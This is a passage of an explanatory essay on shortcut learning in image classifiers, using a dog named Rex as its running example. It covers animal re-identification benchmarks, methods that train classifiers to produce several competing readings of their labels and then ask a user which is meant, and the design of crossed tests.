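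A system can also compare just two photos, without searching a database. *Adapting the re-ID challenge for static sensors* (2024), a paper on identifying zebras, distinguishes this *verification* from ranking a database by similarity. It describes a verification program that can output "same animal", "different animals" or "incomparable". The third output would suit two photos that show opposite sides of a dog. *PetFace* (2024), a collection covering 257,484 individual animals and 319 breed categories, has one test for recognising animals seen in training and another for verifying animals not seen in training. The second test is closer to Rex's case, since an owner's dog is unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

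Lost-pet services can rely on ranking because the owner makes the final decision. Maddie's Fund (2021) identifies Petco Love Lost as the successor to the app Finding Rover. According to AARP, the service compares photos against roughly 250,000 pets. Even if it wrongly matched only 0.1% of them, each search would produce about 250 false matches.

The public figures for these services don't include that rate. MPR News' *Dog gone missing?* (2015) gave Finding Rover's accuracy as "up to 99 percent", without separating missed dogs from false matches. In FOX 13 News' *Pinellas County uses AI facial recognition to reunite lost pets with families*, a county official says that half of the animals whose photos are uploaded to Petco Love Lost get home, compared with about 40% of dogs normally. People who upload a photo may also search harder in other ways, so this difference does not measure how well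 the matching works.

### A cat and its carpets

An owner's photos tend to show the same garden, collar and few rooms, and usually come from one phone. Photos of other people's pets share none of this. A system can therefore do well by recognising the location or the phone that took the picture.

In *How my pet cat taught me a lesson about validation data*, Strick van Linschoten (2022) describes training a classifier to tell a ginger cat named Mr Blupus from a few hundred other ginger cats, whose photos came from a web search. It got 96.5% of the held-out photos right. Using ginger cats as the "no" examples was sensible, because it meant that "ginger cat" did not fit the labels. But Mr Blupus lived indoors in a fairly small house, and his photos showed distinctive sheets and carpets. Strick van Linschoten concluded that the classifier had probably learned to recognise the house.

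To check, Strick van Linschoten kept 118 photos from certain locations out of the training set and added some other photos to it. The new classifier scored 98% on the ordinary held-out photos and 93.2% on those from the unfamiliar locations.

All 118 photos showed Mr Blupus, so a program that answered "Mr Blupus" to everything would have scored 100%. The classifier missed eight of them, but the test did not measure how often it would mistake another cat for him. The test also could not rule out a possibility the author raised, that the classifier was using the iPhone camera or some other quality of the photos. Photos of a different ginger cat on the same carpets, taken with the same phone, would have been more informative.

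### Random splits and splits by date

Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024) measured the same problem on a much larger scale in *SeaTurtleID2022*, using 8,729 underwater photos of 438 loggerhead turtles taken in one Greek bay over 13 years. The scales on each turtle's head form a unique pattern that stays the same for life, but photos from one encounter also share the water, the light and the camera.

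The researchers split the photos into training and test sets in two ways. In the split by date, they put all the photos from a given day in the same set. In the random split, they shuffled each turtle's photos, keeping the same number in each set, so photos from one encounter could end up in both. They trained a network on each split and used it to give each test photo the identity of the most similar training photo.

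| What the photo showed | Right, random split | Right, split by date | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 59.4% | 17.1% | 42.3 points |
| Cropped to the turtle | 80.5% | 34.7% | 45.8 points |
| Cropped to a flipper | 66.0% | 12.2% | 53.8 points |
| Cropped to the head | 87.2% | 69.2% | 18.0 points |
| Background only | 45.1% | 3.9% | 41.2 points |
| Turtle only, background hidden | 59.5% | 14.3% | 45.2 points |

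When the photos were split at random, a network could name the turtle in 45.1% of photos that no longer contained a turtle, but in only 3.9% when they were split by date.

Hiding the background still left an overestimate of 45.2 points, so the background doesn't explain all of it. Photos of a turtle from one encounter also share other features, such as the colour of the light on its shell and the angle of the camera. Cropping and masking therefore can't replace splitting the photos by date. The same would be true of Rex, whose coat might be wet or newly clipped in every photo from one afternoon.

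Misleading surroundings and low resolution both contributed to the low score for whole photos. The network took 224 by 224 pixel images, and in a whole photo shrunk to that size the average head is only about 30 pixels across. Cropping to the head showed the scales in usable detail, and produced the best score on new days and the smallest overestimate. Taking a majority vote over all the photos from one encounter raised the score for heads from 69.2% to 88.4%. Someone looking for Rex could use the same method on a burst of photos.

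*WildlifeReID-10k* (2024) surveyed the available datasets and found that only the turtle collection had a standard split that took account of when the photos were taken. The rest used a random split or had no standard split. The paper proposes splitting by date where dates exist and otherwise keeping groups of very similar photos on the same side of the split. It also keeps about 5% of the animals out of training to test whether a system can recognise that an animal is new. *ApexID* (2026) follows a similar procedure with dates and encounter records, and sets aside about 20% of the eligible animals as unknowns.

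### Hiding the animal

The turtle study covers one species. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, extended the comparison to 34 datasets by outlining the animal in more than 450,000 photos. They ran the same matching task on whole photos, on the animal alone, and on photos without the animal's markings, which they made by blanking out the animal and leaving the background. For species that people identify by surface markings, they also tried a plain silhouette and kept the higher of the two scores.

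The table gives some of their results for MegaDescriptor. Each figure is the percentage of photos whose closest match showed the right individual.

| Animals | Guessing | Whole photo | Animal only | Markings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 3.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 4.2 |
| Loggerhead turtles | 0.5 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 16.1 |
| Holstein-Friesian cows | 3.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 70.9 |
| Amur tigers | 1.2 | 95.9 | 92.4 | 84.4 |
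| Lynx | 1.9 | 61.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Dolphins | 1.6 | 85.2 | 35.6 | 61.4 |

(The turtle scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the network and the matching procedure were different.)

The network did almost equally well on whole photos of zebras and of cows. With the markings removed, it could identify hardly any zebras but still matched 70.9% of the cow photos correctly. Upadhyay and colleagues warn against treating this as a failure of the network, since it also recognised 99.0% of the cows from the animal alone. Either source of information was enough, so we can't tell from the whole-photo score which one the network would rely on if they conflicted, as they would if a known cow moved to a new barn.

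The dolphin scores look worse, because the network did better with the dolphin blanked out (61.4%) than with only the dolphin visible. Some of that 61.4% may come from the dorsal fin rather than the sea behind it, because blanking out a dolphin leaves its outline visible, and researchers often identify dolphins by the outline of the fin.

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, avoided this difficulty by using an image generator to fill the hole with plausible scenery. They scored 16 ways of matching photos of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal by how near the top of the ranking the correct matches appeared. They then divided each method's score on the filled-in backgrounds by its score on jaguars with no background. Three networks had ratios above 1, so they identified jaguars better from the scenery than from the coat. The lowest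 ratio was 0.52, for a network trained on wildlife. A general-purpose network with the same architecture had a ratio of 1.03, which suggests that the training data accounts for most of the difference.

The jaguar study also found a problem with a common remedy for shortcuts. Engineers often flip training photos left to right to add variety. But a jaguar's two sides have different patterns, so a flipped photo shows an animal that doesn't exist. Flipping lowered the score for matching photos of the same side from 0.716 to 0.632 and hardly changed the score for matching opposite sides. If Rex has a patch over one eye, flipping his photos could remove one of the better ways to tell him from another husky.

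Hiding the background during training helps somewhat. Upadhyay and colleagues trained versions of MegaDescriptor with the background hidden in a quarter, half or three quarters of the training photos. With ordinary training, the network did poorly from the animal alone but well from other cues in seven of the 34 datasets. That number did not change when a quarter of the photos had no background, but it fell to four at half and three at three quarters. In some of those datasets, the network still recognised the animals poorly and only became worse at using the other cues.

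Surroundings can also be legitimate evidence. A husky in Rex's garden is more likely to be Rex than a husky in another country. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) therefore keeps evidence from the animal separate from evidence from its surroundings. For the turtles, it combined a network's prediction based on the animal with a separate estimate based on the dates of the photos, which improved accuracy significantly. An owner using such a system could turn off the estimate based on place when she took Rex on holiday, which she couldn't do if a single embedding mixed the garden with the dog.

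### Showing a few photos to an image-text model

An owner could also give a general image-text model a few photos of Rex and ask it to find him in another photo, without training anything or setting a threshold. But these models already recognise dogs well, and one could pick out any dog instead of using the examples to find Rex.

*Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples* (Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model shown photos with an object marked by a box could draw a box around the same object in a new photo. The score was the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered. GPT-4o averaged 27.6% and often described the picture instead of giving a box.

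To improve on this, the researchers trained two versions of the open model Qwen2-VL on frames from three collections of videos made for object tracking. Each training example followed one object through one video, with the frames as far apart as possible so that the object's position and appearance would vary. They also made copies of the examples and replaced the category name with a personal name, so that a jaguar became "John" and an aeroplane "Elizabeth". Knowing what jaguars look like doesn't help a model find "John", so it has to use the example photos.

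| Model | Before training | Trained with category names | Trained with category and personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 31.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 34.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |

The smaller model did not improve on average with the videos alone, and all of its gain came after the researchers added the personal names. On one test set where they replaced the category names in the questions too, the untrained small model scored 16.6% and the trained one 44.8%. *FOCUS* (2026) leaves out the names altogether, so the model has only the pictures to use.

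In all of these tests, the new photo contained the object. Nakamura and Hong (2026) point out in *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models* that a model trained this way always draws a box, even when the object is absent. In a photo library, it would mark something as "Rex" in every picture.

Their alternative still has the model draw a box first. The model then writes out a fixed question, "Do all these boxes have the same object?", and answers it. They trained it on 700 pairs of photos, in which one photo showed the right object and the other a different object of the same category. They measured its answers with the F1 score, as in the test of GPT-5. Half of the test photos contained the object, so a model that always says yes finds every one but is right only half the time, which gives

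$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.667.$$

The next table compares two test sets, with eight example photos for each object. In one, the wrong photos showed an object from a different category, as if the owner had tested her program on cats. In the other, they showed a different object of the same category, like a second husky.

| Method | Wrong photos from another category | Wrong photos from the same category |
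|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| VFM, a detector that learns categories from examples | 0.960 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, given instructions only | 0.983 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, given instructions only | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, after the new training | 0.997 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, after the new training | 1.000 | 0.982 |

VFM is designed to find categories, so it unsurprisingly couldn't reliably tell one member of a category from another. But an owner who tested it only against cats would have seen a score of 0.960 and could easily have concluded that it recognised Rex. The two test sets came from different video collections, which may account for some of the drop in score.

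Instructions alone gave erratic results. With one example photo instead of eight, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same-category test fell from 0.918 to 0.379, while the larger model's score rose from 0.726 to 0.802. These are all open models, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 may do better.

The high scores after training may also overstate how well the models recognise individuals. Nakamura and Hong took the example photos and the matching test photo from the same video, and the wrong photo from a different one, so a model could often answer correctly by matching the scene, much as a network could match turtles photographed on the same day. Finding Rex in July from photos taken in January would be harder, because the photos would have only the dog in common.

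## Methods that find rival readings and ask the user

The January photos don't determine which features belong to Rex, but the owner knows, so a program could ask her. It would have to choose its questions carefully, because answering thousands of questions would take her at least as long as searching the photos herself.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. They use a version of the tank legend in which all the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. They want a classifier that recognises that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks the user about them. They also retell a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to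 tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in their slides.

A program that asks only about photos it is unsure of will miss its confident mistakes. The two-feature classifier described earlier gave Rex on grass a 1.8% chance of being a "yes", so it was more than 98% sure of a wrong answer. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way. Taylor and colleagues discuss classifiers that instead keep a range of possible values for each of their internal numbers. If one of those numbers measured how much the light matters, such a classifier would become unsure about a Soviet tank under cloud. However, it is hard to ensure that the classifier has a number for the light.

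### Choosing a question

In *active learning*, the program chooses which examples the user labels. One way is to keep a list of the rules that fit every label so far and ask about a photo on which they disagree. The owner's answer eliminates some of those rules. The table starts with her first album and shows how many of the three main candidates, and of the full sixteen rules, are left after each question.

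| Photo the program asks about | Owner's answer | Main candidates left | Rules left of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | snow, husky, Rex | 16 |
| Rex on grass | yes | husky, Rex | 8 |
| Another husky on grass | no | Rex | 4 |
| Another husky on snow | no | Rex | 2 |
| A beagle on snow | no | Rex | 1 |

Two questions are enough to single out "Rex" from the three candidates. One would have been enough if the program had started with the photo of another husky on snow, because "no" eliminates both "snow" and "husky". But the program had no basis for choosing that photo first, because each of these four photos splits the candidates two to one.

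With all sixteen rules still possible, the program is no better off than Mitchell's learner without a bias, and has to ask about every kind of photo the owner hasn't labelled. Active learning saves work only if something has already cut down the list of rules. Taylor and colleagues make the related complaint that existing methods usually assume either that the set of rules is very simple or that the test images come from a source the program could sample during training.

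The program also needs suitable photos to ask about. If the owner's library contains only winter photos of Rex, none of them will separate him from the snow. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit for methods that compare data from several sources, such as different albums. If the shortcut behaves the same way in all of them, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a program could generate the image it needs or, more realistically, find one in a large unlabelled collection.

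### Training one network to hold several rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a way to make one neural network produce several rules that fit its labels. In the paper's example, the photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule could go by the animal and another by the ground, and the label on a single photo of a cow in the desert would show which was right.

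Their method, DivDis, uses a network with several *heads*. The heads share most of the network, but each gives its own answer. Training uses the labelled photos and a second, unlabelled collection, in which the animal and the ground don't always go together. It minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

Here L_label is the usual loss for head f_i on the labelled photos, so every head has to fit the labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photos:

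$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where p(a,b) is the share of those photos on which one head answers a and the other answers b. L_reg keeps each head's share of "yes" answers close to a chosen value, so a head can't differ from the others just by answering "yes" to everything. The two λs set how much these terms count.

Mutual information is high whether two heads always agree or always disagree, because one head's answer can be predicted from the other's. A simpler penalty on agreement alone would let one head detect snow and another give the opposite answer on every unlabelled photo, so both would still depend on snow.

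Suppose the owner's unlabelled collection has 25 photos each of Rex on snow, Rex on grass, a beagle on snow and a beagle on grass. Her labels fix the answers for Rex on snow and the beagle on grass, which leaves four possible rules. Some pairs of heads would score as follows.

| Rules the two heads have learned | Same answer on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "snow" and "snow" | 100 of 100 | 1 bit |
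| "Rex" and "Rex, but only on snow" | 75 of 100 | 0.31 bits |
| "Rex, but only on snow" and "Rex or snow" | 50 of 100 | 0.12 bits |
| "snow" and "Rex" | 50 of 100 | 0 |

"Snow" and "Rex" are the only pair with no mutual information, so training pushes the heads towards the two rules the owner must choose between. The program then ranks the unlabelled photos by how much the heads disagree, and the owner labels the top ones. The program keeps the head that agrees with her labels most often. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels.

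The DivDis paper tests the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled land bird on land. It reports *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, and a pair of networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8%. Using the extra labels to choose the better of the two ordinary networks raised the score only to 36.0%, probably because both had learned the background and the user had no good option.

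In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck. In the labelled set, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. When digits and vehicles no longer matched, existing methods did no better than chance, but DivDis got more than 75% right. A single label was enough to pick the better head, as long as the heads disagreed on the labelled picture.

DivDis did worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which the shortcut did not match the label perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, an earlier method. But JTT needed people to mark the shortcut in some of the photos so that the researchers could tune its settings, and the owner couldn't do that if she hadn't thought of snow. When the researchers tuned both methods by average accuracy, which doesn't require those marks, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at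 55.0%.

A good result on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published scores and found that results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on a third collection, NICO++.

### When none of the heads is right

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested DivDis alongside D-BAT, a similar method that penalises agreement directly. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer on the unlabelled pictures. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right half the time, as in the example with 100 photos, and D-BAT worked best when it was always wrong. With other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. An owner who doesn't know what the shortcut is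 can't easily check whether her unlabelled photos have the right mix.

The starting network's architecture and pretraining also mattered. Switching from the best combination to the second best lowered accuracy by between 10 and 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets. In one experiment, the labelled pictures stayed the same while the unlabelled ones changed. With one unlabelled set, a multilayer perceptron got 89.2% right and ResNet-18 got 56.7%. With another, the perceptron fell to 55.4% and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

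*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) found a further problem with losses for making one model disagree with another. Minimising such a loss doesn't always produce the model that disagrees most, even with unlimited data. The paper proposes a replacement loss that might also improve methods like D-BAT.

Adding more heads may not help, because Benoit and colleagues proved that a large set of very different rules can still contain no good one. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for each of four unlabelled photos, and seven heads label them YYNN, YNYN, YNNY, NNYY, NYNY, NYYN and NNNN, with Y for "yes" and N for "no". Any two heads agree on at most two photos, so the set is very diverse, but no head gets more than two right.

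In practice, going from two heads to five made almost no difference. With the second-best starting network, DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the user would always pick the best head, so asking the user better questions could not have raised these scores.

This could easily happen with Rex. Suppose one head learns "snow" and the other learns "husky", and the program asks about a photo of the neighbour's husky on grass. The owner says "no", which favours the snow head. If most of the disputed photos show the neighbour's dog, the program will keep the snow head, even though the owner answered every question correctly.

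### Smiling faces and a re-created tank detector

The company Aligned AI built a benchmark called HappyFaces for programs that produce rival readings. Each picture is a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones the word "SAD". The unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". A program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which unlabelled pictures are mismatched. A person could then choose between the classifiers, and so settle what the labels mean, by labelling one mismatched picture.

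The *mix rate* is the share of conflicting pictures in the unlabelled set. A lower rate makes the task harder. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a test set where all four combinations are equally common. A pair that gets the matching pictures right and guesses on the rest scores 0.75, so only scores above that count as progress. The company reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

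It also found that DivDis did best at a mix rate of around 50%. The formula for mutual information suggests why. At a mix rate of 10%, correct classifiers for the word and the expression give the same answer on 90% of the unlabelled pictures. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the two classifiers have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises the pair it should find. The owner would face the same difficulty with a library in which Rex was nearly always on snow.

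One reader thought the benchmark tested something more ordinary, the ability to cluster images. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters by appearance, match two of them to the labelled pictures, and build both classifiers from the result. The reader doubted that this simple method would win, but expected a specialised clustering algorithm to do better. Another reader worried that people could cheat by cropping each picture to the face or the word.

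The benchmark's creators replied that they meant it as a toy model of a tool that would monitor a classifier in use and help engineers notice when its features stopped occurring together. This explains the benchmark's purpose but doesn't show that clustering would fail. Clustering would probably be harder at low mix rates, where each conflicting combination might make up only 5% of the pictures. It would be harder still in a photo library, which could be sorted by dog, place, season or many other things.

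In 2022 Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated Aligned AI's approach by recreating the tank legend. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and trained a classifier, starting from CLIP, that separated these pictures perfectly. They then gave it unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely correlated. Many of the pictures it rated most tank-like contained no tank.

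Their program proposed a second reading of the labels and picked the pictures on which the two readings disagreed most. The two most extreme pictures alone were enough to show that the second reading was about tanks. The classifier based on that reading then sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

The demonstration shows what a useful question might look like, but the researchers gave no accuracy figures, didn't say how many pictures they used, and didn't explain how the program found the second reading. When a reader asked for technical details, the researchers pointed to a forthcoming paper. The demonstration weakens Gwern's argument that a modern pretrained network would be unlikely to learn brightness. But the researchers chose the pictures to produce the fault, and they don't say whether they randomly brightened or darkened the pictures in training, which was part of Gwern's reasoning.

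### Having people judge the rules

The methods so far ask people about photos. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a proposal, developed with the researcher Paul Christiano, in which people judge the rules for classifying them. In its example, the people labelling photos of dogs don't know the breeds. All the huskies in the labelled set are on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white" fit the labels equally well. Training a neural network may not favour the description of the dog, but a person would find the rule about white pixels absurd.

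The proposal searches for a set of written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels. It chooses

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\Bigl[\log P_{H}(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_{H}(y\mid x,z)\Bigr],$$

where D is the set of labelled photos. P_H(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them gives photo x the label y. People can't judge every possible set of instructions, so one model learns to predict their judgements of plausibility and another learns to predict the labels they would give.

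People use the best instructions from the search to label some of the new photos, including huskies on grass. A final model learns from these examples and labels the rest. It doesn't have to extend a rule from winter photos to summer ones, because people have already done that in their labels.

The plausibility of the instructions counts once, but their fit counts for every photo, so absurd instructions can come out ahead if they are easier to follow. With invented numbers, suppose people give the description of the dog a probability of 1 in 100 and the rule about white pixels 1 in 100,000. Someone following the description gets each label right with probability 0.9, because wolf-like dogs are easy to confuse, while someone checking for white pixels does so with probability 0.99. The description is still ahead after 50 photos, but the rule about white pixels is ahead from the 73rd photo on.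 Barnes's example avoids this problem because the two rules fit equally well.

Finding good instructions would also be hard. A program can improve a network's internal numbers in small steps, but it can't improve a text that way. Words may also be a poor way to explain how to recognise a dog. Barnes suggests adding diagrams, or replacing the text with a neural network that has notes on what its parts detect. But someone could label a snow detector "husky detector" and still fit the training photos. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the detector responded without any sign of ears, a tail or fur. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

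In the discussion that followed, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple claims are, which is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that we have nothing better than the best judgement of a person with AI assistance. If such a person trusted a network's preferences more than their own, they could adopt the network's. Scientists also have to choose among endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer simple ones.

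Ngo also doubted that anyone could judge a long list of claims that interact in complicated ways. Barnes suggested that people could instead compare two versions and say which was more plausible, but didn't know how serious the problem would be in practice. Ngo then asked whether the scheme differed from training a program to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes answered that such a program's explanations might not match its actual reasoning. In imitative generalisation, people have to use the instructions to make the predictions, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't help them predict would score badly.

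David Krueger asked whether the scheme reduced to asking a person to specify the task. Barnes answered that it is meant for datasets too large for anyone to take in. The person supplies the standards of plausibility and fit, and the machine applies them to the data. That's a good answer for the systems Barnes has in mind, which would know far more than their supervisors. But the scheme does reduce to asking the person in Rex's case, because the owner can look through 100 photos in a few minutes and already knows which dog she wants.

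### Vague categories and vague questions

Asking is harder when the user doesn't yet know the answer. Wang and colleagues drew on their interviews with content moderators to build a system that helps people work out what they mean by a vague category. The system splits the category into narrower ones and finds borderline pictures, which for "healthy food" might be salads with creamy dressing. The user labels these pictures and can explain the choice, and a language model rewrites the category's definition. An image-text model then uses the definition to classify pictures.

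The system looks for pictures that are borderline in meaning, not pictures with a predicted probability near 50%. Image-text models can assign probabilities close to 0% or 100% to pictures that people find ambiguous, so these probabilities are a poor guide to which pictures a person would want to think about.

Nine people with no experience as content moderators took part in 18 sessions. Each person used the new system for one concept and searched for borderline pictures by hand for the other. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers pictures with promises of unrealistic rewards for playing games online. After working on a definition for about 45 minutes, each person labelled 200 test pictures. The table gives the average F1 score, measured against those labels.

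| Concept | Method | Short description only | After refining the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | New system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | New system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For each concept, different people used the two methods, so the gains are more informative than the final scores. The gain for "paid to play" was only slightly larger with the new system. The difference for "healthy food" is hard to interpret, because the people who searched by hand started with a score of 0.82 and had little room to improve. With four or five people in each row, one unusual participant could change the result noticeably.

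People also labelled the test pictures *after* refining their definitions, so part of each gain may come from a change in what they wanted, which the short description could not have reflected. These later labels are still the right standard for someone who wants a classifier that matches their considered view. Participants rated the new system as less effort to use, at 3.11 on average compared with 4.67, and all nine preferred it. When searching by hand, they tended to return repeatedly to one kind of borderline case, such as healthy food served with something fried.

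A program that could ask questions would also need to detect when asking would help. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's uncertainty into three parts. *Specification uncertainty* would go away if the user explained what they meant. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so a better model would reduce it. The third part would remain even with a perfect model and a clear question.

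To calculate specification uncertainty, they compare the uncertainty before and after a clarification:

$$H\bigl(p(y\mid x)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_{z}\,H\bigl(p(y\mid z)\bigr).$$

Here x is what the user supplied, z is a full version of what they might have meant, y is the answer, and H is entropy, which is one bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose the owner asks whether Rex is in a photo of her living room, where his portrait hangs on the wall. If she is equally likely to mean the dog or the portrait, the answer is uncertain by one bit, and asking her which she meant would remove all of that uncertainty. If the photo instead shows a distant blur that has an even chance of being Rex, the answer is just as uncertain, but asking what she meant would not reduce the uncertainty.

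Vashurin and colleagues tested whether this measure could pick out inputs with something missing or ambiguous. They generated five possible clarifications for each input and scored the measure by how often it ranked an incomplete input above a complete one, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.77–0.79 on text passages with the key information removed, and 0.60–0.67 on ambiguous questions. On two collections of pictures, where the task was to distinguish pictures with 30% hidden from those with 10% hidden, it scored 0.66 and 0.69.

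On the damaged passages, a standard measure of total uncertainty did nearly as well, scoring 0.73–0.78. The new measure helped more with ambiguous questions, where the standard one was no better than guessing. But a program that used the new measure to decide when to ask would still miss many ambiguous questions or ask about many clear ones.

These tests concern incomplete questions and pictures. The owner's problem is slightly different, because her photo of Rex on grass may be clear while the labels on her other photos are ambiguous. One could apply the same formula by treating "snow", "husky" and "Rex" as possible meanings of those labels. But something would still have to suggest "Rex", just as one of the heads in DivDis has to learn the right rule.

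### Whether noticing is a human skill

In 2026 Armstrong argued that today's AI systems lack a skill people use without thinking. People notice when a situation doesn't fit what they know, pick out the concepts that matter in it, and only then reason about those concepts. According to Armstrong, standard classifiers fail at the first step. They learn to detect light backgrounds instead of wolves, and they keep doing so unless someone retrains them. Language models are good at the reasoning, but they depend on someone else to describe the situation in the right terms.

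To illustrate this, Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story about Plato and the plucked chicken. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model defended the fellow's humanity and even mentioned Diogenes and his chicken, but it never asked whether the fellow might be a chicken.

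One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the people watching Diogenes could see the bird, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that the prompt was misleading but considered this the point, since future systems will be given descriptions that are accidentally or deliberately wrong. The test used only one prompt and one model, and Armstrong didn't report how many people would have recognized the chicken from the same text.

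Armstrong accepted that a language model with a good program for describing scenes could solve this puzzle, but expected the combination to fail elsewhere, arguing that self-driving cars still need human oversight because they can't cope consistently with new situations. Waymo already runs driverless rides, although with remote human assistance.

Another reader agreed that language models generalise less well than people but thought that most people exaggerate the gap. The DivDis experiments also narrow Armstrong's claim about classifiers. An ordinary network trained on pictures whose birds match their backgrounds gives no sign that its labels are ambiguous, but researchers can train one that does if they have unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match and if one of the network's heads happens to learn the bird.

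## Test designs that would reveal the mismatch

However she trains her classifier, Rex's owner can find out what it has learned by testing it on photos for which "snow", "husky" and "Rex" give different answers. Her held-out photos can't show this, because the three give the same answer on all of them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that this also affects decisions made during training. Engineers use held-out photos to choose settings and to decide which version of a classifier to keep, and a shortcut that works on all the photos will make the wrong version look as good as the right one.

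### A crossed test for Rex

A crossed test for Rex needs three kinds of dog on two kinds of ground. Suppose the owner collects 50 photos of each combination, 300 in all. The table shows how many of each 50 the three rules classify correctly.

| Photos | Right answer | "Snow" | "Husky" | "Rex" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex on snow | yes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rex on grass | yes | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Other huskies on snow | no | 0 | 0 | 50 |
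| Other huskies on grass | no | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Other breeds on snow | no | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Other breeds on grass | no | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All 300 | | 150 (50%) | 200 (67%) | 300 (100%) |

The separate rows are more informative than the totals. A program that always answered "no" would also score 67% but never find Rex. The rule "Rex, but only on snow" would score 83%, which might look acceptable for a difficult task, but it would miss every photo of Rex on grass. Of the sixteen rules that fit the first album, all except "Rex" get at least one row completely wrong.

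A real classifier probably won't follow any of these rules exactly. It might find 48 of the 50 photos of Rex on snow and 15 of those on grass. The difference between those two rows would show how much it relies on the ground, and the difference between the rows for other huskies and other breeds would show how much it relies on breed.

How much the test reveals depends on the photos in each row. If all 50 photos of "other huskies on snow" show the neighbour's dog, they test only whether the classifier can tell Rex from that dog. If they all come from one walk, they have the same light and weather, which is why the turtle researchers kept each day's photos together. And if the owner took every photo of Rex with her phone and downloaded all the others, a classifier using the rule "taken with this phone" would score 300 out of 300.

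### How an average hides a failure

The crossed test gives each combination equal weight, but the combinations aren't equally common in a photo library. Suppose 45% of the owner's photos show Rex on snow, 50% show other breeds on grass, 2% show Rex on grass, and the other three combinations make up 1% each. On a random sample from this library, the snow rule would score about 96% and the husky rule about 98%, so the owner could reasonably think either program was nearly finished.

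Testing each combination separately avoids this, but 50 photos is a small number. If a classifier makes an error on a fraction p of some kind of photo, the chance that it gets 50 independent photos right is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

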